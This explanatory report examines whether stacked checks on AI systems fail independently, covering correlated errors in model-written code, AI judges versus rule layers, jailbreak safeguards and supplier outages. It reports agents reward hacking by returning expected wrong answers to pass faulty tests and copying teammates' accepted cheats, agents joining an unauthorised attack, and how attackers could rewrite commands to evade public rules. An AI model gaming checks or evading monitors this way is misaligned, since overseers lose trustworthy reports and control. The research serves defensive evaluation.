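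The firm would do better to stop and investigate whenever its three programs disagreed. The shared mistake could then go unnoticed only in the 816 trios (4.7%) where all three programs make it. However, work would be interrupted more often, since one faulty program could stop it.

Changing the tool or language was a poor way to avoid the mistake. The 21 programs that failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. In 87 of the 121 pairs, the programs came from different coding tools. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool failed, so choosing Codex would have worked better than mixing several tools, but nobody could have known that without testing the tools.

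Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The specification was ambiguous about how to compare angles, and two reasonable methods gave different answers in borderline cases. Clearer wording would fix that. The circle mistake instead came from misunderstanding geometry, like the students' mistake about straight lines, and a developer could catch it by testing three points that are nearly in line.

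### How much of the ideal gain voting achieves

Judging a method requires more than one small program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and had the remaining programs vote in groups of three or five. A group succeeded on a problem only if its majority passed every test.

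The average success rate was 88% for one program, 90% for a vote of three and 91% for a vote of five. If the programs had failed independently, a vote of five would have succeeded about 95% of the time, so the actual vote achieved 44% of the possible gain over a single program. The table shows how this share depended on what the five programs had in common.

| | Share of the ideal gain when the five programs had the same one | Share when they had different ones |
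|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompting style | 42% | 44% |

The firm would therefore gain very little by asking one model for several versions with different prompts, even if it told the model to be unconventional, as one of the three prompt styles did. Using different models worked better, and some pairs were much better than others. Groups of programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 69% of the ideal gain.

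The calculation of the ideal gain assumes that every test is equally hard. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from tests that are hard for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts, and not from a flaw that the models inherited from a common source. But when the researchers read about 650 of the faulty programs, they found many shared mistakes. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, and most of them made the same basic error of using the overall size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were arranged.

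No group of models beat the best single model, which is the result that counts most against diversity. GPT-OSS alone succeeded 98% of the time, and the best mixed pair reached 97%. Weaker models can outvote a strong one, so a firm that wants one good answer should usually start with the best model it can afford. The result is a weaker argument against a second layer of defence, because a layer that can only refuse actions does not outvote the first.

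### Pairs in which both programs must fail

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, studied pairs of programs that fail only if both programs do, which is closer to layered defence. They compared programs written by 14 models with thousands that people had submitted to a programming website before language models were in common use. To see how the benefit of pairing changes as programs improve, they removed the least reliable programs step by step until the rest had a chosen average failure rate.

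The table shows the failure rate of a single program divided by that of a pair. The 3n+1 task is to find the longest number sequence whose first number is in a given range, and the Factovisors task is about divisibility.

| Task and average failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
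| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In both tasks, the best pair combined a human program with an AI one. It achieved 63% of the improvement expected from independent programs in one task, but only 0.4% in the other. These figures are two points from long curves, and the most extreme values on such curves are unreliable. One set of 3n+1 programs, for example, showed a more than 2.9-million-fold improvement. Almeida and colleagues warn that when only a few faulty programs are left, one remaining kind of mistake can dominate the result.

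The 3n+1 task shows how human and AI programs can complement each other. On 3,725 of its 5,000 tests, about 43% of the human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of those from commercial AI models did. Exactly 3,725 tests give the larger end of the range first, and many of the human programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would always come first. On a third task, human programs did fairly well, while most of the AI programs failed nearly every test, possibly because they did not print the answers in the required format.

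### Errors across models and suppliers

Checking often means judging a finished answer, so the firm also needs to know whether different models misjudge the same cases. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes after allowing for their accuracy, and found that the mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that were similar to them. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in errors across more than 350 models in 2025, and that errors were also more alike when two models came from the same supplier.

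The evidence on capable models is mixed. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones because they avoided simple mistakes that many of the others made. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) likewise found that the errors of its weaker models rose and fell together across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. As models improve, they may first stop making the simple mistakes common among weak models and later stop making the mistakes peculiar to each model, so that the remaining errors are mainly on cases that are hard for all of them. *Three Ceilings* (2026) includes the later stage in its economic model, but nobody seems to have tracked the same models through both stages.

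A rising correlation does not necessarily mean that more mistakes get past two models. If each model misses a share p of the harmful cases, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the earlier covariance formula becomes:

joint miss rate = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose two older models each miss 20% of cases, and their misses have a correlation of 0.2. Both models will miss 7.2% of cases. If two newer models each miss 5%, both will miss only 2.6% of cases, even if the correlation has risen to 0.5. The newer pair is much safer, although its joint miss rate is proportionally further above that of independent models.

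The newest measurement also suggests that accuracy matters more than the choice of supplier. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 downloadable models from five families to judge the same true and false claims. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity, which was more accurate than its written answer. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the internal activity, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

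The formula helps explain why the benefit was so small. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims cuts it to 6.3%. Joint acceptance in the experiment ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a firm would learn far more by testing particular pairs than by checking which companies made the models.

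Such a test normally requires someone to know the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They asked models about each claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models each accept both statements, both are wrong about the false one. The method misses any falsehood that both models accept while rejecting its opposite, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

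Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a larger group fails together. Chen tested 67 models from 21 suppliers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. No method of choosing among the 67 answers could have got those 17 problems right. However, 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key or the automatic marking would make every model look wrong at once. Panels of AI judges have a similar weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

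Separately built models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas between people it is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so consulting all three models would have added only a little to consulting one.

A firm can do better than choosing suppliers at random by comparing how their models respond to open-ended prompts. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models 100 such prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' responses together, because responses with similar structure compress better as a pair. After the researchers controlled for length and character frequency, models with more distinct responses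 were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than random groups of similar ability. Differences in meaning had no such benefit once the researchers controlled for structure. The method does not require knowing any correct answers, but the models it selects are still far from independent.

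### When one agent copies another

In all these experiments, the systems worked separately. They failed on the same cases because those cases were hard or because the systems had something in common, such as training data. Agents that interact can also fail together because one influences another, even if they would have behaved differently alone.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any task they could not complete properly. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, while a cheating agent made its program return the wrong answer that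 the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's earlier code and see whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose a firm uses two agents as separate layers, and each cheats 7% of the time when isolated. If they cheat independently, both cheat 0.5% of the time. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheats and copies 94% of them, both cheat at least 6.6% of the time. The firm would lose nearly all the benefit of the second agent without any change to either model.

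A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when they had no teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced this to the statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same statement, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in a team did so. A careless sentence in shared instructions can therefore be a common cause of failure even if the agents never see each other's work.

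Catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would work better.

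Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the record did not show whether the cheat had passed the check, one warning in the team's chat reduced cheating to about 20%. When the record showed that the cheat had passed, 82% still cheated after the same warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours and none of the work carried an acceptance label. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap might exist without copying, for instance if neighbours faced the same tempting problem. The experiments that varied what each agent saw are stronger evidence of influence.

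Cheating carried over to new problems in some conditions. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting each task with a fresh agent is therefore an easy precaution, though these experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test.

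Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and in two downloadable ones. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A model like that could stop a cheat from spreading through a team, a benefit of diversity that tests of isolated models would not reveal. Relying on the supplier's name would be unwise, however, because Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

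Using a different model may help with mistakes that come from shared training, while separating the agents' records helps with copying. Both causes can be present in one incident. In 2026, hundreds of agents took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and few refused. Tieman and Markou cite this as a case of near-identical agents failing together. But the agents also coordinated with each other, so we cannot tell from the incident alone how many would have joined in if they had worked separately.

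### What would settle how much diversity is worth

Most of these studies compare average pairs or groups of models on benchmark questions, but a firm has to decide whether to spend the same money on a second model from another supplier, a better model from the same supplier or an ordinary testing tool. A trial could compare all three on real code changes, some with planted faults, and count the faults that get past every check and the harmless changes that the checks stop. If the other supplier's model were as accurate as the better model from the same supplier, any remaining difference between their results would be the value of diversity.

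The trial should run each arrangement twice, once with the systems isolated and once with the shared records they would use at work. Failures that coincide even in isolation must come from hard cases or a shared origin. If many more failures coincide when the systems share records, the increase is due to the systems influencing each other through those records, and separating the records may help more than buying another model.

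The main obstacle is the number of cases needed. To distinguish reliably between the joint miss rates of same-family pairs (9.8%) and mixed-family pairs (8.9%), researchers would need about 16,000 harmful cases for each arrangement, or fewer if they tested every arrangement on the same cases. A single firm is unlikely to have that many, but it may not need them. If a different supplier's model would have to halve the joint miss rate from 10% to 5% to justify its cost, about 430 cases for each arrangement would usually be enough to tell whether it does.

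## Whether stacked checks on AI agents fail independently

The booking firm uses two kinds of automatic check on its agents, a rule layer and an AI judge. In October 2026, Yang measured how often a harmful action that gets past one kind also gets past the other, by giving the same agent actions to a rule layer and several judges. The firm can't learn this from experiments on programs and benchmark questions. Other researchers have asked similar questions about chatbot safeguards and, much earlier, about antivirus software.

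### One rule layer and four AI judges

The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might take, such as commands that delete files or send data elsewhere. Of these, 560 were harmful enough to block and 379 were harmless. The other 180 deserved only a warning, and Yang left them out of the error counts. The rule layer had 174 rules that looked for known patterns in an action's text. The judges were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A layer could also refer an action to a person, and referrals count as catches in the figures here unless otherwise noted.

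The judges did not see each action's human-written description, because it could give away the answer. On one set of 87 harmful actions, a judge running on a DeepSeek model missed five without the descriptions and none with them.

| Pair | Share each missed alone | Share both would miss if independent | Share both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

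Opus alone missed 59 harmful actions. Adding Haiku reduced that to 29, while adding the rule layer instead reduced it to 7. The rule layer was less accurate than Haiku, but it helped far more because it rarely missed the same actions as Opus. Opus's misses had a correlation of about 0.43 with Haiku's and close to zero with the rule layer's.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. If n independent layers each miss a share m of harmful actions, their joint miss rate is m multiplied by itself n times, so n is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of m. Real layers have different miss rates, so the formula uses their geometric mean, which for two layers is the square root of the product:

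equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) ÷ log(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

Haiku and Opus: log 0.0518 ÷ log 0.1054 = 1.3

rule layer and Opus: log 0.0125 ÷ log 0.1188 = 2.1

The two judges together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. The rule layer and Opus had a value above 2, which means they failed together slightly less often than they would have if their failures were independent. That pair had only seven joint misses, so its true value could plausibly be between 1.7 and 2.5.

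The statistic reaches its lower limit when the two layers' misses overlap completely, so that the joint miss rate equals the better layer's miss rate. This limit is exactly 1 when both layers have the same miss rate, and much higher when their miss rates are very different. Suppose one layer misses 50% of harmful actions and the other misses 1%, all of which the first layer also misses. The first layer adds no protection, but the formula gives 1.7.

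Yang ran into this problem with a second rule engine that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Complete overlap would have given it a score of at least 1.83 with each judge, so its actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 are less impressive than they look. The main rule layer does not have this problem on the full set of actions, because its miss rate is similar to the judges'. Its lowest possible score with Opus is 1.06.

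The other combinations showed the same pattern. The six pairs of judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the four pairs of a judge with the rule layer to between 1.8 and 2.1. All three Anthropic judges together were equivalent to only about 1.5.

### Judges from other suppliers

It is unclear how much of the same benefit the firm would get by buying its second judge from a different company. GPT-5.5 at first seemed more independent of the Anthropic judges than they were of each other. Its three pairings with them scored 1.4 to 1.6, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs of Anthropic judges. But GPT-5.5 referred far more actions to a person than the others did, and the gap halved when Yang counted referrals as misses. Part of the remaining gap may come from how the verdicts were collected, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of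 the model version or settings.

A judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provided a cleaner test because Yang recorded which model answered every request. With referrals counted as misses, its pairs with the other four judges scored from 1.26 (with the OpenAI judge) to 1.34, about the same as a pair of Anthropic judges. The DeepSeek judge paired with the rule layer scored 1.83. This agrees with evidence from other fields that models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes.

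The judges may fail together because some actions are hard to recognise, or because the judges share a particular blind spot. Yang estimated how much of the excess in joint misses came from hard cases by checking how many of the remaining layers had also missed each action. The estimate ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which layers were used for scoring and how referrals were counted, so the data cannot settle why the judges fail together.

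The 65 actions that disguised a command, for example by encoding it, got past two judges at once less often than the other actions did. Attackers often use such disguises, which could plausibly have been a blind spot shared by both judges. The finding is weak evidence because it depends on very few joint misses, but it suggests that the firm should not assume that disguised commands are its main problem.

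### What an extra layer adds

A firm that already runs three judges may care more about how many additional attacks a fourth layer would catch than about independence itself. Yang took each possible group of three from the four judges and added either the remaining judge or the rule layer. Across the four groups, the added judge caught a total of 21 more harmful actions, and the rule layer caught 31 more.

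Because the rule layer judged actions differently, it also raised new false alarms. It wrongly stopped 17 of the 246 harmless actions in two of the test's three sets. Each of the four original judges had wrongly stopped at most one of those 17, so adding the rule layer to any of them would have produced at least 16 new false alarms, or 6.5% of the harmless actions. At that rate, the booking firm would get about 650 more false alarms in a day of 10,000 actions. Ordinary work probably contains fewer harmless commands that look like attacks than the test did, but the firm should measure this before it switches the rules on.

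Improving one layer also helps less if another layer already catches the same harmful actions. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud systems, which cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%. The combined layers stopped no more harmful actions than before, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

The new rules even made the rule layer look less independent. On the set of actions where they had most of their effect, its score with Haiku fell from 2.03 to 1.81. The same actions still got past both layers, but the rule layer now caught more of the actions that Haiku already caught, so Haiku also missed a larger share of those the rule layer still missed. This was a single pack that caught fewer than 20 additional actions, so other packs may do better. Before paying for one, the firm could test it on harmful actions that its existing layers have let through.

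### When a referral counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. If every referral counts as a catch, it missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and was easily the best judge. If referrals count as misses, it missed 9.8%, about as many as the others. The table shows how the way referrals are counted affects several combinations.

| Layers | Harmful actions missed, referrals counted as catches | Harmful actions missed, referrals counted as misses |
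|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 8 | 55 |
| Three Anthropic judges | 26 | 32 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 |
| Rule layer and Opus | 7 | 7 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2 |

On the first count, four judges do slightly better than the rule layer with Opus. On the second, they miss nearly three times as many actions. According to Yang, the choice reversed five conclusions in the study, and counting referrals as catches always favoured the judge that made the most of them:

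- GPT-5.5 went from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its misses went from weakly correlated with the other judges' to about as correlated as theirs were with each other.
- It appeared to catch 21 actions that all three Anthropic judges had missed, but eight of those were referrals.
- The apparent benefit of using another supplier halved.
- On one set of actions, the advantage of pairing a judge with the rule layer instead of another judge went from clear in half of the comparisons to clear in all of them.

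Neither way of counting is right for every firm. If nobody is available at night and referred actions go ahead after an hour, a referral is a miss. If a person reviews each referral, the judge's effective miss rate is 1.4% plus 8.4% times the share of referred attacks that the person approves. The rate is 2.3% if the reviewer approves one in ten of those attacks, and 5.6% if the reviewer approves half.

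### Why independence is still unproven

A correlation near zero in one test does not establish independence. Yang would claim independence only if a miss by the rule layer changed the odds of a miss by the judge by at most a factor of two in either direction. Yang set this standard before collecting the final verdicts, but after seeing results from an older set. None of the four pairs met it. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, the plausible effect ranged from cutting the odds to about a third to multiplying them by ten. For three of the pairs, the test was too small to show independence even if the layers were independent.

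A second, looser standard required a correlation below 0.30. All four pairs met it, but Yang rejected it as useless because two judges that clearly tended to miss the same actions also met it. The data support only the weaker conclusion that the rule layer and the judges had no detectable tendency to miss the same actions.

The rule layer also did badly on material its default rules were not written for. It missed about 6% of harmful actions in two of the three sets, but 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud systems, login management and automated pipelines for releasing software. Independence helps much less when a layer is this weak. If a rule layer misses half of all attacks and an independent judge misses 10%, the pair misses 5%, about as many as Haiku and Opus missed together. In the third set, pairing a judge with the rule layer was not clearly better than pairing it with another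 judge in any of the 12 comparisons.

All three sets came from the project that produced the rule layer, so Yang also tried 558 risky commands collected by another team. Every layer did badly on these. With referrals counted as misses, the rule layer missed 77% and the judges 60% to 73%. To compare the pairs fairly, Yang placed each one on a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for independence:

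| Commands tested | Rule layer with a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own three sets | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| The other team's set | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

On the other team's commands, the rule layer was still more independent of the judges than the judges were of each other, but only about halfway to full independence. Much of the overlap seemed to come from commands that were hard for every layer. A firm would gain less from combining rules and judges if its attacks looked more like that set than like the original three.

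Nobody in these tests tried to get past the layers deliberately. The rules are public, so an attacker could download them and rewrite a command in private until no rule matched it. The rule layer would then miss everything from that attacker, leaving the firm with only the judge. The judge's miss rate might also rise, since the attacker could look for wording that misleads it. The rule layer in the study only matched patterns in text, so the results provide little evidence about limits that work in other ways, such as refusing every connection to an unapproved address.

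### Safeguards against jailbreaks

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tests safeguards against an attacker who does adapt. It uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an open model called Vicuna, including filters that look for odd text, a separate AI model that checks prompts and answers, and probes that read the chatbot's internal activity. A program then attacked each safeguard separately, rewriting its prompts for 100 harmful requests until they worked or it ran out of attempts.

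An earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's work, which Yang cites, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 between the safeguards' failures. In that version, attacks on different safeguards could follow the same random choices, which can make the failures look more correlated than they are. Alotaibi and Ahmed corrected this in November 2026 and still found substantial correlations. The 15 pairs that did not include the AI model that checked prompts and answers had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

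The researchers also attacked the chatbot three times with no safeguards in place. Any two of those attacks succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. Failures of different safeguards were correlated to about the same degree, and the data did not show that any particular pair of safeguards shared a flaw. Most of the correlation came from the requests, because the chatbot would answer some readily and others hardly ever. When the researchers allowed for this, the average correlation between safeguard failures fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

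That explanation may not apply to every chatbot. With Llama 2, which refuses far more requests, the same adjustment only reduced the average from 0.29 to 0.19. Attacks on the unprotected Llama 2 also varied so much between runs that the researchers could not use them as a comparison.

Correlation can mislead when it is very low or very high. The AI checking model had correlations of at most 0.11 with the other safeguards on Vicuna, mainly because it stopped nearly everything and so had few failures that could overlap with theirs. Two safeguards were perfectly correlated when Alotaibi and Ahmed gave them the same 800 attack prompts. Neither blocked any of the prompts, so both passed on exactly what the unprotected chatbot produced. A firm that looked only at the correlation might replace one of them with a more diverse safeguard and miss that neither was blocking anything.

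The booking firm could compare its judges in a similar way by running one judge twice on the same harmful actions. If the two runs share about as many misses as that judge shares with another company's judge, then adding the other company's judge helps little more than running the first one again.

### Diversity among antivirus engines

Despite the results for AI judges, two layers of the same kind can be worth having, as they are with antivirus software. An antivirus engine recognises malicious programs partly by their signatures, which are patterns taken from known examples. In *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) collected 1,599 malicious programs that had attacked decoy computers in 2008 and sent each one to the signature engines of 32 products every day for about a month. No engine caught everything, but 18%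 of the 496 possible pairs did, and about a third of the pairs did better than the best single engine.

Of the 91 pairs of strong engines, 46 caught everything, compared with 11 of the 84 pairs that combined a strong engine with a weak one. Some pairs caught no more than their better engine did alone, because the other engine also missed everything that the better one missed.

In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) removed the six worst engines and looked at larger groups. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) repeated the work with malware from 2012 in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* A group succeeded in either study if any one of its engines raised an alarm.

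| | Malware from 2008 | Malware from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious programs | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines | Best 26 of 32 | Best 35 of 42 |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |
| Most engines to miss the same program on one day | 14 | 31 |

The gains were smaller the second time, and one program in the later study got past nearly all the engines at some point. Combining engines from different companies still clearly helped. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a fuller analysis of the 2008 data, found that a pair of engines missed about a tenth as much as a single engine on average. By contrast, adding Haiku to Opus only halved the misses.

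The engines still did not fail independently. Sixteen of the 26 missed less than 1% of the tests and the other ten missed less than 10%, so the average engine missed less than 4.5%. If the engines had failed independently, pairs would have missed at most 1/22 as many tests as single engines. Some programs were hard for all the engines, including the ten best.

A second company probably helped more here because each antivirus company writes its own signatures, often from different samples and with different priorities, whereas language models learn from much of the same text. If that is right, the benefit depends on how separately the layers acquired their knowledge, and using a different kind of mechanism is only one way to keep that knowledge separate. Antivirus companies share some knowledge because VirusTotal, the testing service in these studies, passes samples on to them. A new attack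 might therefore get past more engines at once than the studies suggest.

Engine makers also respond at different speeds. A new malicious program gets past an engine until that engine's maker writes a signature for it, so a firm with two engines is exposed only until the faster maker does so. But the benefit depends on letting either engine raise the alarm. When Bishop and colleagues required two engines out of three to agree, fewer than 5% of groups caught everything, compared with 52% when one was enough. None of these studies measured false alarms, so they can't show whether the extra detections are worth the extra interruptions.

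### Judges that change without notice

These measurements all describe particular versions of each layer, and a supplier can change a model without the customer noticing. Yang sent the actions to Opus in 112 batches and asked for Opus 5 each time, but the service answered 50 of them with the older Opus 4.8. In 12 of those batches, the switch came after the model refused. In 36, the only sign of the change was a field recording which model had answered each call, so customers who don't save that field would not know about it.

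The switches were spread unevenly across the three sets. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the set that was hardest for the rule layer, but 50% and 32% in the other two. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. A firm that tested its judge on one kind of action could still rely on a different model for another kind.

A change of version can alter a judge's behaviour a great deal. Yang collected verdicts from two versions of Sonnet, one of them twice:

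| Model | Harmful actions missed, of 560 | Harmless actions stopped, of 379 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 95 | 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, later collection | 21 | 76 |
| Sonnet 4.6, earlier collection | 38 | 6 |

The newer version missed more than four times as many harmful actions as the older one did in the later collection, but it stopped far fewer harmless ones. The two collections from Sonnet 4.6 also differ sharply in false alarms. They used different instructions and presented the actions differently, so a firm can accidentally change its judge's behaviour without changing the model.

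The overlap between layers was much more stable than their individual miss rates. In the later collection, where Yang fixed the versions of all three Anthropic judges, pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers and the rule layer with a judge was equivalent to 1.9 to 2.2, counting referrals as misses. The firm can therefore be more confident that a rule layer will catch attacks the judges miss than about the exact share of attacks that will get through.

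Antivirus engines have also long been prone to stop detecting malware they once caught. Gashi and colleagues found that one engine detected 586 of the 1,599 malicious programs but later missed them, probably because of updates to its rules. In the 2012 data, Cukier and colleagues found an engine that missed malware in less than 1% of its tests overall but had at some point stopped detecting 139 of the 922 programs. They suggest that companies may delete a signature because it causes false alarms, or replace many narrow signatures with a few general ones.

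A second layer can compensate for such a change if the two layers do not change at the same time. Gashi and colleagues describe two engines that each failed to detect the same program on several days but failed together on only one day. Two judges from one supplier are less certain to provide this protection. The booking firm might run its agents on Opus 5 and its judge on Opus 4.8 so that they differ at least slightly. If the supplier answers the agents' requests with Opus 4.8 without telling the firm, the same model will be checking its own output.

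The firm can request a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, and record which model handles each call. It should also keep a set of harmful and harmless actions to run through all its layers whenever the model or the instructions change. The firm should run the same test after updating the rule layer, but between updates that layer returns the same result for the same command.

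## Whether competing AI suppliers fail at the same time

A second judge from another supplier tends to miss the same attacks as the first, but it could still take over if the booking firm's usual judge went down, as long as its own supplier was not down too. On the morning of 3 September 2026, three of the largest AI suppliers had outages at the same time.

### Three outages in one morning

The outages affected Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. They also stopped coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The table gives the times in Pacific Time, taken from the companies' status pages and a statement by OpenAI to WIRED.

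| Service | Began | Ended | Length | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | 2 h 53 min | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | 3 h 35 min | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 | 34 min | A routing error |

On these figures, all three services were down together for 34 minutes. However, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status record, shows the incident open from 7:58 to 9:55, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second period of errors at OpenAI. Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) put the overlap at 93 minutes, the time from the start of OpenAI's trouble to Claude's recovery. Some users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google recorded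 no incident.

Early reports blamed companies that serve all three suppliers. Mathrubhumi repeated a theory that part of Microsoft's Azure cloud had failed. Others suspected Cloudflare, whose failure in November 2025 had taken ChatGPT and the social network X offline together (Insurance Journal, 2025). But Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*), and Microsoft, Amazon and Google reported no cloud outages that day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that the suppliers could still share a dependency that public status pages do not show.

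The Memphis outage is a more plausible link, at least between Claude and Grok. Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of the Memphis data centres. The two services failed within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. According to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), Claude's users received "overloaded" errors, which would fit a sudden loss of computers.

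There are also reasons for doubt. Anthropic runs Claude in other companies' data centres too, and its service recovered 49 minutes before Grok did. If Anthropic rents the whole of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs in a different building, so a single fault would have had to affect something the buildings share, such as power or network connections. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI did not explain what went wrong in Memphis.

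Nobody has established a common cause for the three outages. OpenAI later added a write-up to its incident page, but no company is known to have linked its outage to another's.

### How often unrelated outages would overlap

The timing looks too neat for chance, but this depends on how often each supplier has an outage. All three are down together if one of them fails while the other two are already down. If each supplier has n outages a year and is down for a share p of the time, and the outages are unrelated:

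expected triple overlaps per year = 3 × n × p²

For two particular suppliers, the figure is 2 × n × p. The table applies these formulas to outages that each last three hours.

| Outages at each supplier | All three overlap | Two particular suppliers overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One a month, at any hour | Once in about 1,600 years | Once in about 10 years |
| One a week, at any hour | Once in about 20 years | About twice a year |
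| One a week, in a 40-hour working week | Once in about 14 months | About eight times a year |

The last row may be the most realistic, because demand peaks during working hours and engineers make most of their changes then, which makes the shared working day a mild common cause of outages. The right-hand column shows how much more likely the events of 3 September would be if one fault stopped both Claude and Grok, since only OpenAI's outage would then be a coincidence.

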